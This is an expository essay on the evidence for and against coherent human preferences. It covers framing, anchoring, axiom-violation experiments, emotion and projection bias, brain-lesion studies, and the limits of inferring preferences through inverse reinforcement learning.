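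Cailloux and Destercke treat such reversals as evidence that preferences are incomplete. They define a preference as an attraction that stays the same over a reasonable time and when irrelevant details change. On this definition, anyone whose answer depends on the wording has no preference between the options. The definition is reasonable for an adviser, who should not recommend a programme because of how a leaflet describes it. But it treats some real preferences as missing. A shopper may firmly prefer the cheaper of two phone contracts and still pick the other because its fees are in small print.

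### Arbitrary starting points

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed that valuations can be orderly even when their starting point is arbitrary. The researchers asked business students whether they would buy various products at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, students whose digits were in the lowest fifth offered about $16 on average, and those in the highest fifth offered about $56.

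Yet almost all the students offered more for a highly rated wine than for a more ordinary one. The researchers called this combination "coherent arbitrariness". An irrelevant number sets the general level of a person's valuations, but she still values things sensibly relative to one another. An economist who studied only one such student might find orderly preferences and never suspect that a different number would have produced different ones.

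A set of utility functions could produce this pattern. Every function ranks the better wine higher, but they assign it different monetary values, and the arbitrary number determines which function the student uses that day. She would have a real preference between the wines but only a range of acceptable prices, like Aumann's cocoa drinker and his range of odds.

The strength of the effect is less clear. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated another of the experiments, in which people named the payment they would want for listening to an unpleasant noise, and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. The large differences among the business students therefore don't reliably show how much an arbitrary number usually changes the amounts people name.

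### Choosing from a budget

When the wording and method stay the same, many people come fairly close to maximising a utility function. Syngjoo Choi and colleagues (2014) gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 budgets to divide between two accounts. A fair coin toss determined which account paid out, and the exchange rate between the accounts varied from one budget to the next. A participant contradicts herself if she picks division A when she could have had B, then picks B when she could have had A with money left over.

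A standard index of consistency measures how much a person's budgets would have to shrink for all the contradictions in her choices to disappear. It is zero for a fully consistent person. The average among Dutch participants was about 12 per cent, and people with more education and income tended to be more consistent.

In *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior*, Kurtz-David, Persitz and colleagues (2019) gave 33 people 108 such choices each in a brain scanner. Nobody was fully consistent, but the median index was only 3.6 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for simulated people who chose at random. More severe contradictions went with more activity in brain regions that also tracked how much the subjects valued what they chose. Kurtz-David and colleagues infer that many contradictions come from random variation in how the brain computes value. But one of these regions also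 responds to how difficult a choice is, so difficulty may explain some of the activity.

These results are good evidence that people have consistent preferences over simple amounts of money. They do not contradict the results on wording and anchors, because everyone saw the same kind of graph throughout. A person could be almost perfectly consistent in this task and still answer the two versions of the disease problem differently.

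### Do people stand by their violations?

Leonard Savage made the typical choices when he first saw Allais's problem. After laying out the tickets in a table, he switched to the equivalent of C and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether other people react as he did. They first used coloured circles to explain various axioms to subjects, and asked whether they wanted to follow each one. If a subject accepted an axiom, a computer used it to make some of her choices. For instance, if she accepted transitivity and picked A over B and B over C, the computer would pick A over C for her. About 85 per cent of subjects accepted each axiom, while only about 10 per cent accepted its opposite, such as a rule that would pick C over A after the same choices.

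The subjects then chose between lotteries, and those who had accepted an axiom violated it about as often as those who had not. When they saw a conflict between an axiom and their choices, they changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47 per cent of cases, dropped the axiom in 13 per cent, and changed nothing in most of the rest.

Subjects changed their choices in 66 per cent of violations of transitivity but only 34 per cent of violations of independence. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and found that only transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives led people to revise their choices significantly more often than the opposite axioms did. The independence of irrelevant alternatives requires someone who picks an option from three to pick it again when one of the others is removed. In a new experiment with 451 people, they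 confirmed the result for this axiom, though the effects were smaller.

For von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, they found no such difference. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's own online study of 500 people, subjects who had accepted the axiom changed their choices to fit it in 31 per cent of cases, and those who had accepted its opposite changed their choices to fit that equally often. Some people apparently revise their choices to fit whatever rule they have accepted. Bayle and colleagues also cite experiments by Humphrey and Kruse in which people kept violating independence after hearing Savage's arguments for it.

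People may leave a violation in place without endorsing it. Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested dominance, the rule that a person should take the lottery with better chances of winning larger prizes. Ninety per cent of subjects accepted the rule, and 85 per cent of those subjects violated it at least once. They left 49 per cent of these violations unchanged, though hardly anyone would want worse odds of winning money. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of the more complicated axioms even when someone points them out.

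*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that only a handful of experiments have tried to separate mistakes from deliberate violations of the axioms, and that these involve some sort of teaching. People who revise their choices after a lesson may have corrected an error, or the lesson may have given them a new preference.

### Four explanations of an inconsistent choice

A person who contradicts herself may have made an error, or she may have formed a preference while answering. She may also have a stable preference that breaks an axiom, or a gap that she fills differently each time. These explanations predict different behaviour:

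| Explanation | When she answers again | When she sees the contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Error | She usually gives the answer that fits her ranking | She corrects the answer that does not fit |
| Preference formed while answering | Her answer depends on the wording or method, in a predictable direction | She has no earlier preference to return to |
| Stable preference that breaks an axiom | She gives the same answers | She keeps her choices and rejects the axiom |
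| Gap | She may pick either option, but not one that is worse than another on offer | She may keep or change either answer |

The economists Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok (2006) worked out which choices gaps in preferences allow. In the earlier job example, a woman with a gap may pick the library over the improved bank job and later the original bank job over the library, but she must never pick the original bank job when the improved one is available. Gaps therefore cannot explain the violations of dominance in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, which are probably errors. Dohmen and Gerasimou found that subjects who became consistent with practice scored higher on cognitive ability tests than those who did not, which is further evidence of error.

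Error is a less convincing explanation for inconsistent choices when someone picks each of two options about half the time. Regenwetter and colleagues say that this is not uncommon, and that a theory with error rates near 50 per cent is unsatisfying. Such a person may be indifferent between the options or may have a gap in their preferences. The small-improvement test can help to distinguish the two, but experiments that let people decline to choose offer more direct evidence of a gap.

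Allais's problem is the best case for stable preferences that violate an axiom. People's choices lean strongly in one direction, and some people stand by them after hearing the argument for the independence axiom. A person who values certainty for its own sake may not be making a mistake. To show that a particular person has such stable preferences, an experimenter would need to see her make the same choices repeatedly and reject the axiom once she clearly understands it.

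Framing effects and anchors fit best with the idea that people form preferences while answering, because they shift answers in a predictable direction. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) reported that people who saw both versions of the disease problem were typically puzzled by their conflicting answers. Even after rereading, they wanted the sure rescue in one version and the gamble in the other, but they also wanted to be consistent. If they had misread a question, they would have known which answer to change.

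A person may also form a preference in this way where she had none before, so both explanations can be true of her. If she chooses the option that is certain to save some people, and chooses it again a month later when the question describes the outcomes as deaths, she has probably formed a lasting preference, but if she switches whenever the wording changes, her choice depends on the wording.

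## Does emotion make preferences incoherent?

A person's answer to a question can depend on her state as well as on the wording. Someone who skipped lunch will pay more for a sandwich than she would after a large meal, and an angry man may send an email that he would have deleted an hour later. The claim that emotion makes preferences incoherent conflates three separate claims. There is very good evidence that emotion changes what people want, and fairly good evidence that it makes them mispredict what they will want later. There is much weaker evidence that it makes their choices inconsistent even while their state stays the same.

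### Visceral states

Hunger, thirst, pain, craving and anger are bodily or emotional conditions called visceral states. The economist George Loewenstein (1996), in *Out of Control*, defined them as states that feel good or bad in themselves, usually bad, and that change how much a person wants other things at the moment. Hunger, for example, is unpleasant and makes food more attractive.

Loewenstein distinguishes these states from tastes. A person's taste for jazz over opera changes slowly, with experience and reflection. Her hunger changes within hours, for reasons she can usually foresee, and leaves her lasting tastes as they were. In his model, the utility of a plan is a sum over times t:

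U = Σ<sub>t</sub> u(v<sub>1</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>, α<sub>1</sub>, t), …, v<sub>n</sub>(x<sub>n</sub>, α<sub>n</sub>, t)).

Here x<sub>1</sub> might be a meal and α<sub>1</sub> the person's hunger when she eats it. The inner function v<sub>1</sub> gives the value of the meal at that level of hunger. The outer function u contains her stable tastes, such as whether she prefers dining out to dancing.

This model doesn't make preferences incoherent, since it makes sense to eat when hungry and to take painkillers when in pain. Loewenstein thinks problems arise when visceral states become intense. A slightly sleepy person sensibly goes home early, but a very sleepy one stays in bed when she should get up, which is why some people put the alarm clock across the room. At the extreme, people fall asleep at the wheel without deciding to.

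Loewenstein illustrates the change in wants with a study by Christensen-Szalanski (1984), who asked pregnant women whether they wanted anaesthesia during childbirth. Most preferred to do without it, but most of those women changed their minds once they were in labour and in pain. Christensen-Szalanski attributed the reversals to a general tendency to give extra weight to whatever is close in time. Loewenstein replies that, if so, some women should have changed their minds shortly before labour, and none did. Women who had given birth before also reversed their decisions.

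The reversals show that pain changed what the women wanted, but not that they failed to predict this change, because a woman may expect to want pain relief and still hope to manage without it.

### Choosing next week's snack

To find out how well people allow for a change of state, Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 employees in Amsterdam. The employees chose between fruit and unhealthy snacks such as chocolate bars and crisps, for delivery a week later. Some chose right after lunch, when they were full, and others late in the afternoon, when they were hungry. The researchers also told them at which of these two times the snack would arrive. This made four groups of 50, and the percentages choosing an unhealthy snack were as follows:

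| State when choosing | Snack arrives when hungry | Snack arrives when full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78 | 42 |
| Full | 56 | 26 |

(The counts in the paper imply 44 instead of 42 and 54 instead of 56, a difference of one person in each group.)

People allowed for their future state. Both hungry and full employees chose unhealthy snacks more often for a time when they expected to be hungry. But their current hunger also affected their choices, although it would be irrelevant a week later. Among those whose snack would arrive when they expected to be hungry, 78 per cent of employees who were hungry when they chose picked an unhealthy one, compared with 56 per cent of those who were full.

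Read and van Leeuwen used time of day as a stand-in for hunger, so late-afternoon tiredness may explain part of the difference. Fisher and Rangel (2014), in *Symmetry in Cold-to-Hot and Hot-to-Cold Valuation Gaps*, varied hunger directly and asked people to bid on foods. Hungry people bid 20 cents too much for a snack they would eat when full, and full people bid 19 cents too little for one they would eat when hungry. The two gaps are nearly equal, so being calm or well fed does not seem to make people better at predicting what they will want in another state.

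### Projection bias

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, turned this pattern into a formula. Let u(c, s) be the utility of consuming c in state s. A person who is now in state s′ predicts that utility as:

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − a) × u(c, s) + a × u(c, s′).

The number a lies between 0 and 1 and measures her projection bias. She predicts her future wants perfectly if a is 0 and expects them to be exactly the same as her current ones if a is 1. In between, she knows which way her wants will change but underestimates how much.

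Suppose a snack is worth 10 dollars to her when she is hungry and 2 dollars when she is full, and a = 0.5. She is hungry now and is buying a snack to eat after dinner. She expects it to be worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 dollars, so she pays 5. After dinner it is worth only 2, and she regrets buying it. She can also make the opposite mistake. When she is full, she expects a snack for tomorrow afternoon, when she will be hungry, to be worth 6 dollars, so she refuses to pay 7 for something that will be worth 10.

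An experiment with coffee mugs gives a rough idea of the size of a. Loewenstein and colleagues report that, on average, people who had received a mug wanted $6.37 to sell it, while people without one would pay $1.85. When the owners guessed what the others would pay, they guessed $3.93 on average, which is 46 per cent of the way from the true answer to their own price. The people without mugs guessed that owners would ask $4.39, which is 44 per cent of the way from the true answer to their own price. These were guesses about other people, though, and owning a mug is a much milder condition than hunger or pain.

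The bias can do more damage when a purchase lasts. Suppose a woman would use a tent on 20 days and each day's use is worth 5 dollars to her on average, so the tent is worth 100 dollars. The shop charges 110. On a sunny day, camping seems worth 8 dollars a day. If she projects half of the difference onto all 20 days, she values the tent at 100 + 0.5 × 20 × (8 − 5) = 130 dollars and buys it. On a rainy day she would undervalue the tent and not buy it, but she can come back to the shop many times. Since returning a tent is usually harder than buying one, a single sunny day is enough to leave her with a tent she overpaid for. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that projection bias leads people to buy too many durable goods.

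At any one moment, the biased person may still have coherent preferences, because she ranks her options by a single set of predicted values. The incoherence appears over time, and somebody could exploit it. Suppose she is full and has a snack for tomorrow afternoon, when she will be hungry. She expects it to be worth 6 dollars to her then, so she sells it for 7. The next afternoon it is worth 10 dollars to her, so she buys it back for 9. She ends up with the same snack and 2 dollars less. Each trade seemed good to her at the time, as in a money pump, but her loss came from a wrong prediction. If she had predicted her hunger correctly, she would not have sold the snack for less than 10 dollars.

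Learning about the bias may not remove it. Loewenstein and colleagues note that a shopper could know that she generally buys too much when hungry and still misjudge each item she puts in her basket. She would do better to eat before shopping than to try to correct her estimates in the shop.

### Misprediction or disagreement?

People who plan one thing and do another may have correctly predicted what they would want but disagreed with it. Ulysses knew that the Sirens' song would make him want to steer towards them, so he had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't act on that preference.

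The second half of the snack experiment suggests that this sort of disagreement is common. A week later, the researchers let everyone choose again. About 70 per cent of those who had first chosen fruit now took an unhealthy snack, while only about 5 per cent of those who had chosen an unhealthy snack switched to fruit. Many of those who switched were in the same state both times. An employee who was hungry on both afternoons could use her present appetite to predict what she would want, but she might still plan to have an apple and then take a Mars bar. Read and van Leeuwen compare such people, who demand self-control of themselves next week but not today, to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette.

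A person can reverse her choice in this way even if she predicts every consequence correctly. Read and van Leeuwen give an example with two goods. I​n the period when a person receives it, the healthy option yields 25 units of utility, followed by 200 in the next period. The unhealthy one yields 100 in each. Suppose she counts everything that does not happen immediately at half its value:

- If she receives her choice now, the healthy option scores 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125, and the unhealthy one 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150.
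- If she receives it a period later, the healthy option scores 0.5 × 225 = 112.5, and the unhealthy one 0.5 × 200 = 100.

She plans to eat well and then doesn't, although she knew all the numbers from the start.

*Challenging the Intrapersonal Empathy Gap* describes an experiment designed to distinguish mispredicting one's later preferences from disagreeing with them. The study put each subject into a "cold" state of reflection and a "hot" state of impulsiveness, in one order or the other. Subjects could commit to their first choice, so those who foresaw a change of mind and disapproved of it could prevent it. The experiment found evidence that people in a hot state mispredict what they will want in a cold one, but no evidence of the opposite error. Some apparent mispredictions by calm people may therefore be deliberate attempts to restrain themselves.

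This explanation fits Fisher and Rangel's results less well. If full people had bid too little for snacks to restrain their hungry selves, they would probably have given more weight to how healthy the food was. But the gaps came from how people judged visceral features such as taste, and healthiness did not seem to matter. So each explanation is probably right in some cases. People misjudge how good food will taste when they are hungry, and they also plan diets they suspect they will not follow.

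### Whose ranking counts?

Much apparent inconsistency disappears if the description of an outcome includes the person's state. Suppose a woman pays 8 dollars for a snack before dinner and refuses to pay 3 for the same snack afterwards. If "a snack while hungry" and "a snack while full" are treated as different outcomes, worth 10 dollars and 2 dollars to her, one utility function explains both choices. Economists call such preferences state-dependent, and they can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

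This does not resolve the disagreement in the snack experiment, because the description already includes the person's state when eating. Suppose an employee will be hungry next Tuesday afternoon. She prefers chocolate for that afternoon if asked while hungry, and fruit if asked while full. The outcomes are the same in both cases, and only her ranking has changed. One could also add her state when choosing to the description, so that "chocolate on Tuesday, chosen while full" becomes a separate outcome. But almost any behaviour would then count as consistent, and it would still be unclear which snack to give her.

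Read and van Leeuwen suggest that the relevant preferences are those the person will have when the consequences arrive. This is plausible for a choice between two flavours of crisps, since that is when she will eat them, but much less so for a recovering heroin user, whose craving will be strongest when he can act on it. Loewenstein describes a man who relapsed after a long abstinence and knew at the time that it was a disaster for him. His earlier decision to stay off the drug deserves priority because he still agreed with it during the relapse.

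Childbirth is a harder case. A woman in labour knows more about her pain than she did a month earlier, which is a reason to follow her later preference. But severe pain also crowds out her other goals, including any she had when she decided against anaesthesia. She therefore does not have a complete view of what is at stake either before labour or during it.

The mathematics of incomplete preferences can represent such a conflict. If u<sub>1</sub> is the woman's utility function when she is calm and u<sub>2</sub> is her utility function when she is in pain, an adviser who gives neither priority can treat the two as a multi-utility set, which leaves a pair of options unranked whenever the functions disagree about it. But this gap is in the adviser's summary of her preferences, and she may have a clear ranking at each moment.

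### Stress and fatigue

Emotion could change what people want while still leaving them with a clear ranking at each moment. If it also made them inconsistent, their choices should become more erratic while they are upset. There is little evidence that this happens. *Stress and risk* (Parslow and Rose, 2022) reports a pre-registered experiment with 194 people, designed to distinguish a change in preferences from random noise. Acute stress did not significantly change their attitudes to risk. People with lower cognitive ability chose more erratically, but stress did not significantly alter that relationship. *No effect of glucocorticoid and noradrenergic activity on consistency in prosocial choice* (Lüpken, Schnitzler and Kalenscher, 2025) reports that the activity of two chemical systems involved in stress had no effect on how consistently people made choices affecting others.

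Mental fatigue, however, may make people's preferences less stable. Mullette-Gillman, Leong and Kurnianingsih (2015), in *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies*, had 47 students do a tiring memory task for 60 to 90 minutes, while 25 others watched nature films or cartoons. Both groups chose between gambles and sure sums of money before and afterwards. Fatigue didn't change people's average willingness to take risks. But in choices about gains, the correlation between people's attitudes to risk before and after was 0.56 in the tired group and 0.94 in the rested group. For losses, the correlations were 0.32 and 0.74. Apparently some tired people became more cautious and others bolder, so the changes cancelled out.

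The researchers noticed this pattern only after collecting the data, and the figures for gains come from small groups because the researchers could not calculate a risk attitude for everyone. A lower correlation also doesn't show that anybody's preferences were intransitive, since a tired student could have had one consistent ranking before the task and another after it. Mullette-Gillman and colleagues also cite a study by Levy and colleagues (2013) in which going without food made people's attitudes to risk less variable, so unpleasant bodily states do not always make people choose more erratically.

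### Is emotion needed for coherent choice?

Some neurologists have argued that people would choose worse without emotion. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Antonio Damasio proposed that bodily feelings learned from past experience mark options as good or bad, so a person can discard most of the options without lengthy calculation. He called these feelings somatic markers.

The idea comes largely from patients with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, in the lower middle part of the front of the brain. *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) recounts the case of a patient known as EVR, whose basic intellectual abilities seemed intact after such damage. He could spend hours comparing restaurants' menus and seating plans, and driving to each one to see how busy it was, without deciding where to eat. He also put all his savings into a business with a man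 of doubtful reputation, against his family's advice, and went bankrupt.

Several later studies found that groups of patients chose in cycles more often than healthy people did. But a person can also choose in cycles when their ranking is transitive and changes from one choice to the next, as with the student's adviser whose favourite meeting place depended on the day. The patients' cycles are therefore not conclusive evidence that the damaged area is necessary for transitive preferences.

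Yu, Dana and Kable (2022) tried to separate the two explanations in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*. They tested 13 people with ventromedial damage, 10 with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe and 20 healthy people of similar age and education. Everyone chose between artworks, between brands of chocolate and between gambles. Each category had five items, which made ten pairs, and each pair came up 15 times. The researchers then applied the test that Regenwetter and colleagues had used on students' choices between gambles.

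The 13 patients were each tested on three categories, and none of these 39 tests showed a significant violation. People with other frontal damage had one violation in 30 tests, and healthy people had five in 60.

The patients' choices were less stable, however. Yu and colleagues fitted a model in which a person accumulates evidence for each option, with some random variation, and chooses when the evidence reaches a threshold. The random variation was about a third larger in the patients than in the healthy group, and no other part of the model differed significantly between the groups. In a separate set of pairs that people saw only once, about 10 per cent of the patients' choices went against their own overall ranking, compared with 6 per cent for healthy people. Yu and colleagues counted these as cyclical choices, as earlier studies had done. The rate was 9 per cent in people with other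 frontal damage, so this result is not specific to ventromedial damage.

The patients' perfect record on transitivity is a little less impressive than it looks, because even people who choose by tossing a coin usually pass this test. But the patients were not choosing at random. One of them picked a favourite artwork over each of the other four at least 93 per cent of the time.

It is also unclear how much emotion these patients had lost. Messimeris and colleagues report that in one gambling task, patients with this kind of damage enjoyed winning money as much as other people did and had normal bodily reactions to it. But after eating their fill of a food, patients kept choosing pictures associated with it, as if they had not taken into account that they no longer wanted it. This suggests that the damaged area helps people adjust their choices to their current state, which is different from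 giving them a ranking in the first place. The lesion studies are therefore only an indirect test of Damasio's claim.

These studies also provide little evidence about completeness. Yu and colleagues used forced choices, which can hide preferential gaps, and the patients chose at least as quickly as healthy people. EVR's hours of driving between restaurants look more like a failure to reach a ranking than a circular ranking. He may have had a preferential gap, or he may have been unable to stop gathering information. An experiment that let such patients postpone or decline a choice, for a small penalty, could help distinguish these explanations.

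## Can preferences be recovered from irrational behaviour?

A person's choices depend on her preferences, but also on her beliefs, her mistakes, how hungry she is and how a question is worded. A machine that learns from her behaviour observes only the choices. To infer her preferences, it has to assume something about how they lead to her choices, and it cannot check that assumption from the choices alone.

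### From actions to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The programmer supplies the reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. Writing this function is easy for chess, where a win can count as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. It is much harder for a robot that has to scramble an egg, an example Rawat and Rust (2026) repeat in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

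Inverse reinforcement learning avoids the problem by inferring the reward function from the actions of someone who already does the task well. Stuart Russell proposed the idea in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published the first algorithms in 2000. The basic method has four steps:

1. Describe the states a person can be in, the actions open to her, and the probability that each action leads to each next state.
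2. Record what she does in each state. This is her policy.
3. For a candidate reward function, calculate how much reward her policy would collect and how much other policies would collect.
4. Keep the candidates under which no other policy does better than hers.

Many reward functions make the observed policy optimal, including one that gives every action a reward of zero, since all policies then tie. Ng and Russell therefore looked for the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. Even so, someone who walks from A to B may do so because she likes B or because she dislikes A, as Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) point out in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*.

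Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding 5 to each, leaves her ranking of policies unchanged, just as a utility function has no fixed scale. If she always acts optimally, observing her in more situations can reduce the remaining ambiguity. For example, if she still leaves A when the road to B is closed, she probably dislikes A.

The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Its developers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. But Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, warn that a model can match the paths people take without recovering their preferences. A driver who has never heard of a side road will look as if she dislikes it. This mistake doesn't make predictions of her usual route worse, but it could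 badly mislead a planner who wants to know whether she would use the side road if it had a sign.

### The noisy-rational model

If a method requires perfect behaviour, a single slip can rule out the true reward function. Most later work therefore uses the noisy-rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which a person picks better actions more often but not always. The model first needs the value of each action, including its later consequences:

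Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ<sub>s′</sub> T(s′ | s, a) max<sub>a′</sub> Q(s′, a′).

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a in state s, and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The probability that she takes action a is then:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ<sub>a′</sub> exp(βQ(s, a′)).

The rationality parameter β measures how reliably she picks the better action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always takes the best action. For a single choice between A and B, the formula reduces to:

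P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B)))).

With β = 1, she picks A 88 per cent of the time if it is worth 2 units more than B, and 62 per cent of the time if it is worth half a unit more. The machine works backwards from her observed choices, searching for the reward function that makes them most probable.

Econometricians have used the same formula since the 1970s, but Rawat and Rust show that econometricians interpret it differently. In econometricians' dynamic discrete choice models, a person always picks her best option. Her choices look random only because she knows things the economist does not, such as that her knee hurts today. The formula follows if these hidden influences have a particular probability distribution. Inverse reinforcement learning often derives the formula by adding a small reward for varying one's actions, but Rawat and Rust doubt that people value this kind of variety.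 They also cite a third derivation, by Matějka and McKay, for a person for whom learning about her options takes effort.

These interpretations can fit the same choices but call for different help. Suppose a woman walks to work four days out of five and takes the bus on the fifth. An assistant should remind her to walk if taking the bus is a slip, but leave her alone if she takes it when her knee hurts.

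### Preference and competence

Suppose a person picks A over B 80 per cent of the time. By the formula, the odds of 4 to 1 equal exp(β(R(A) − R(B))), so:

β × (R(A) − R(B)) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

Her choices fix this product but not the two numbers in it:

| Rationality parameter β | Reward difference R(A) − R(B) | Description of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | She clearly prefers A but makes a fair number of mistakes |
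| 10 | 0.139 | She slightly prefers A and chooses carefully |
| −1 | −1.39 | She prefers B and tends to pick the worse option |

Observing a million more choices would give a more precise estimate of the 80 per cent but would not rule out any row. The first two rows differ only in scale, which matters if β changes, as it probably does. Suppose she picks tea over coffee 80 per cent of the time when rested, and jazz over opera 80 per cent of the time when tired. If tiredness halves β, her preference for jazz is twice as strong as her preference for tea. A machine that assumes a constant β will treat the two preferences as equally strong, and may prioritise the weaker one when she cannot have both.

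The third row is more serious because it reverses her ranking. People do make the same mistake repeatedly in particular situations, though the row seems absurd as a description of a whole person. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, mention someone who smokes every day and wishes he could quit. A noisy-rational model could predict his smoking very well and still be wrong about what he values. More data would correct the error if his lapses were random, but they always go the same way, so more data makes the machine more confident that he wants to smoke.

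### Any behaviour fits any reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a machine could learn about a person's wants if it assumed nothing about her rationality. They describe her by two parts. Her reward function R contains what she wants. Her planner p is everything that turns her wants into actions, including her skill, her biases and her blind spots. Together they produce her policy π:

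p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann separate this problem from a lack of data by supposing that the machine already has her complete policy, which specifies what she would do in every situation. Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Her complete policy is therefore compatible with every reward function.

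A machine that maximises a reward function compatible with a person's behaviour can do great harm. Its regret is the reward it loses by not following the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017), which shows that for any policy the machine follows, there is a reward function for which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward function. Without further assumptions, that reward function may be the person's own.

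This much is unsurprising, because no one can learn much about anything without assumptions. The usual remedy is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and show that the rule does not identify the right planner and reward.

Take a woman who drinks coffee every evening, sleeps badly and says she regrets it. A sensible explanation is that she values sleep more than coffee but underestimates what the coffee will do. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three degenerate explanations that fit her behaviour equally well:

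| Her reward function | Her planner | What an assistant would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for everything | Produces her actual behaviour, whatever she wants | Nothing that happens to her matters |
| 1 for each thing she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | She never makes a mistake, so keep the coffee coming |
| −1 for each thing she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Everything she does is a mistake, so stop her |

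All three are about as simple as an explanation can be. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take the shortest program for any planner and reward function that fit her behaviour. Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function turns it into a program for the behaviour itself.
2. So the shortest program for her behaviour is at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any explanation of it.
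3. Each degenerate explanation needs only the program for her behaviour and a few more lines.
4. So each degenerate explanation is at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation there is.

A fourth explanation reverses both the reward function and the planner in the sensible one. Let −R be the reward function with every sign reversed, and let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its opposite. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, because the two reversals cancel out. On this account, the woman wants to sleep badly and reliably plans against her own wishes. Reversing two signs takes hardly any extra code, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish what she wants from its opposite.

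These results assume a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation takes only a single character, but they would need to know the explanation first. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that measures that count a program's running time don't help.

They also conjecture, without proof, that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to state how strong each of her biases is in each situation, and people disagree about what counts as a bias. Even the same person may judge her own values differently if the questions come in a different order. The conjecture is plausible, since even a well-studied effect such as anchoring varies in size between experiments. But the main conclusion does not depend on it, because if the explanations were equally simple, simplicity still could not be used to choose between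 them.

People face the same problem when they judge one another, yet they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. The two call these assumptions normative because observation alone cannot supply them. For example, most listeners take the coffee drinker's regret as evidence that she values sleep, but a machine without such assumptions would treat her complaint as another action to explain.

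Examining how a person's brain reaches a decision might help identify their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker game in which Alice has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have calculated that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and believe from his confidence that his hand is even better. Her call fits both explanations, although their reward functions are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, her code could show whether she estimated the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. But anyone reading the code would still have to assume that a variable named "cards" represents the cards, and the parts of a brain don't have even these labels.

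### Assuming a particular bias

One reply is to build known biases into the model. Evans and colleagues did this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of an outcome d days away by 1 + kd. With k = 1, she prefers 110 dollars in 31 days (worth 3.44 to her now) to 100 dollars in 30 days (worth 3.23). On day 30, she takes the 100 dollars instead. Similarly, many employees in the snack experiment chose fruit in advance and then took an unhealthy snack.

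Their model includes two kinds of people with this bias: naive people, who do not foresee that they will change their minds, and sophisticated people, who do. Suppose one of each wants to eat at a vegetarian café. The naive person takes the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. The sophisticated person takes a longer route to avoid the shop. The program infers a person's tastes, beliefs, discounting and noise all at once from such walks, by calculating how probable each combination makes the person's actions.

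In one test, a drawn character ate at the doughnut shop twice and took the long way to the café once. The program gave a 59 per cent probability that she preferred the café, whereas a model without the bias inferred that she preferred doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54 per cent chose the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this result is compatible with an even split and is weak evidence that the program reasons as people do. The test also cannot show whether the program or the people were right, because the character had no real preferences.

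False beliefs add another unknown. If the noodle shop is closed, she may have taken the long walk because she wanted noodles and did not know it was closed. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show that observers may be unable to infer an agent's beliefs from its behaviour, even when the agent has no biases and they know its goal. In their example, an AI system chooses the best treatment for each patient. Two different beliefs about how blood pressure affects the disease are consistent with everything the system has done, but they would lead it to choose opposite treatments for patients on a new drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level.

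A machine with an accurate model of a person's bias can infer more about her preferences from irrational behaviour than from rational behaviour. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards she prefers, so her path doesn't reveal her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she prefers, which shows the machine which one it is.

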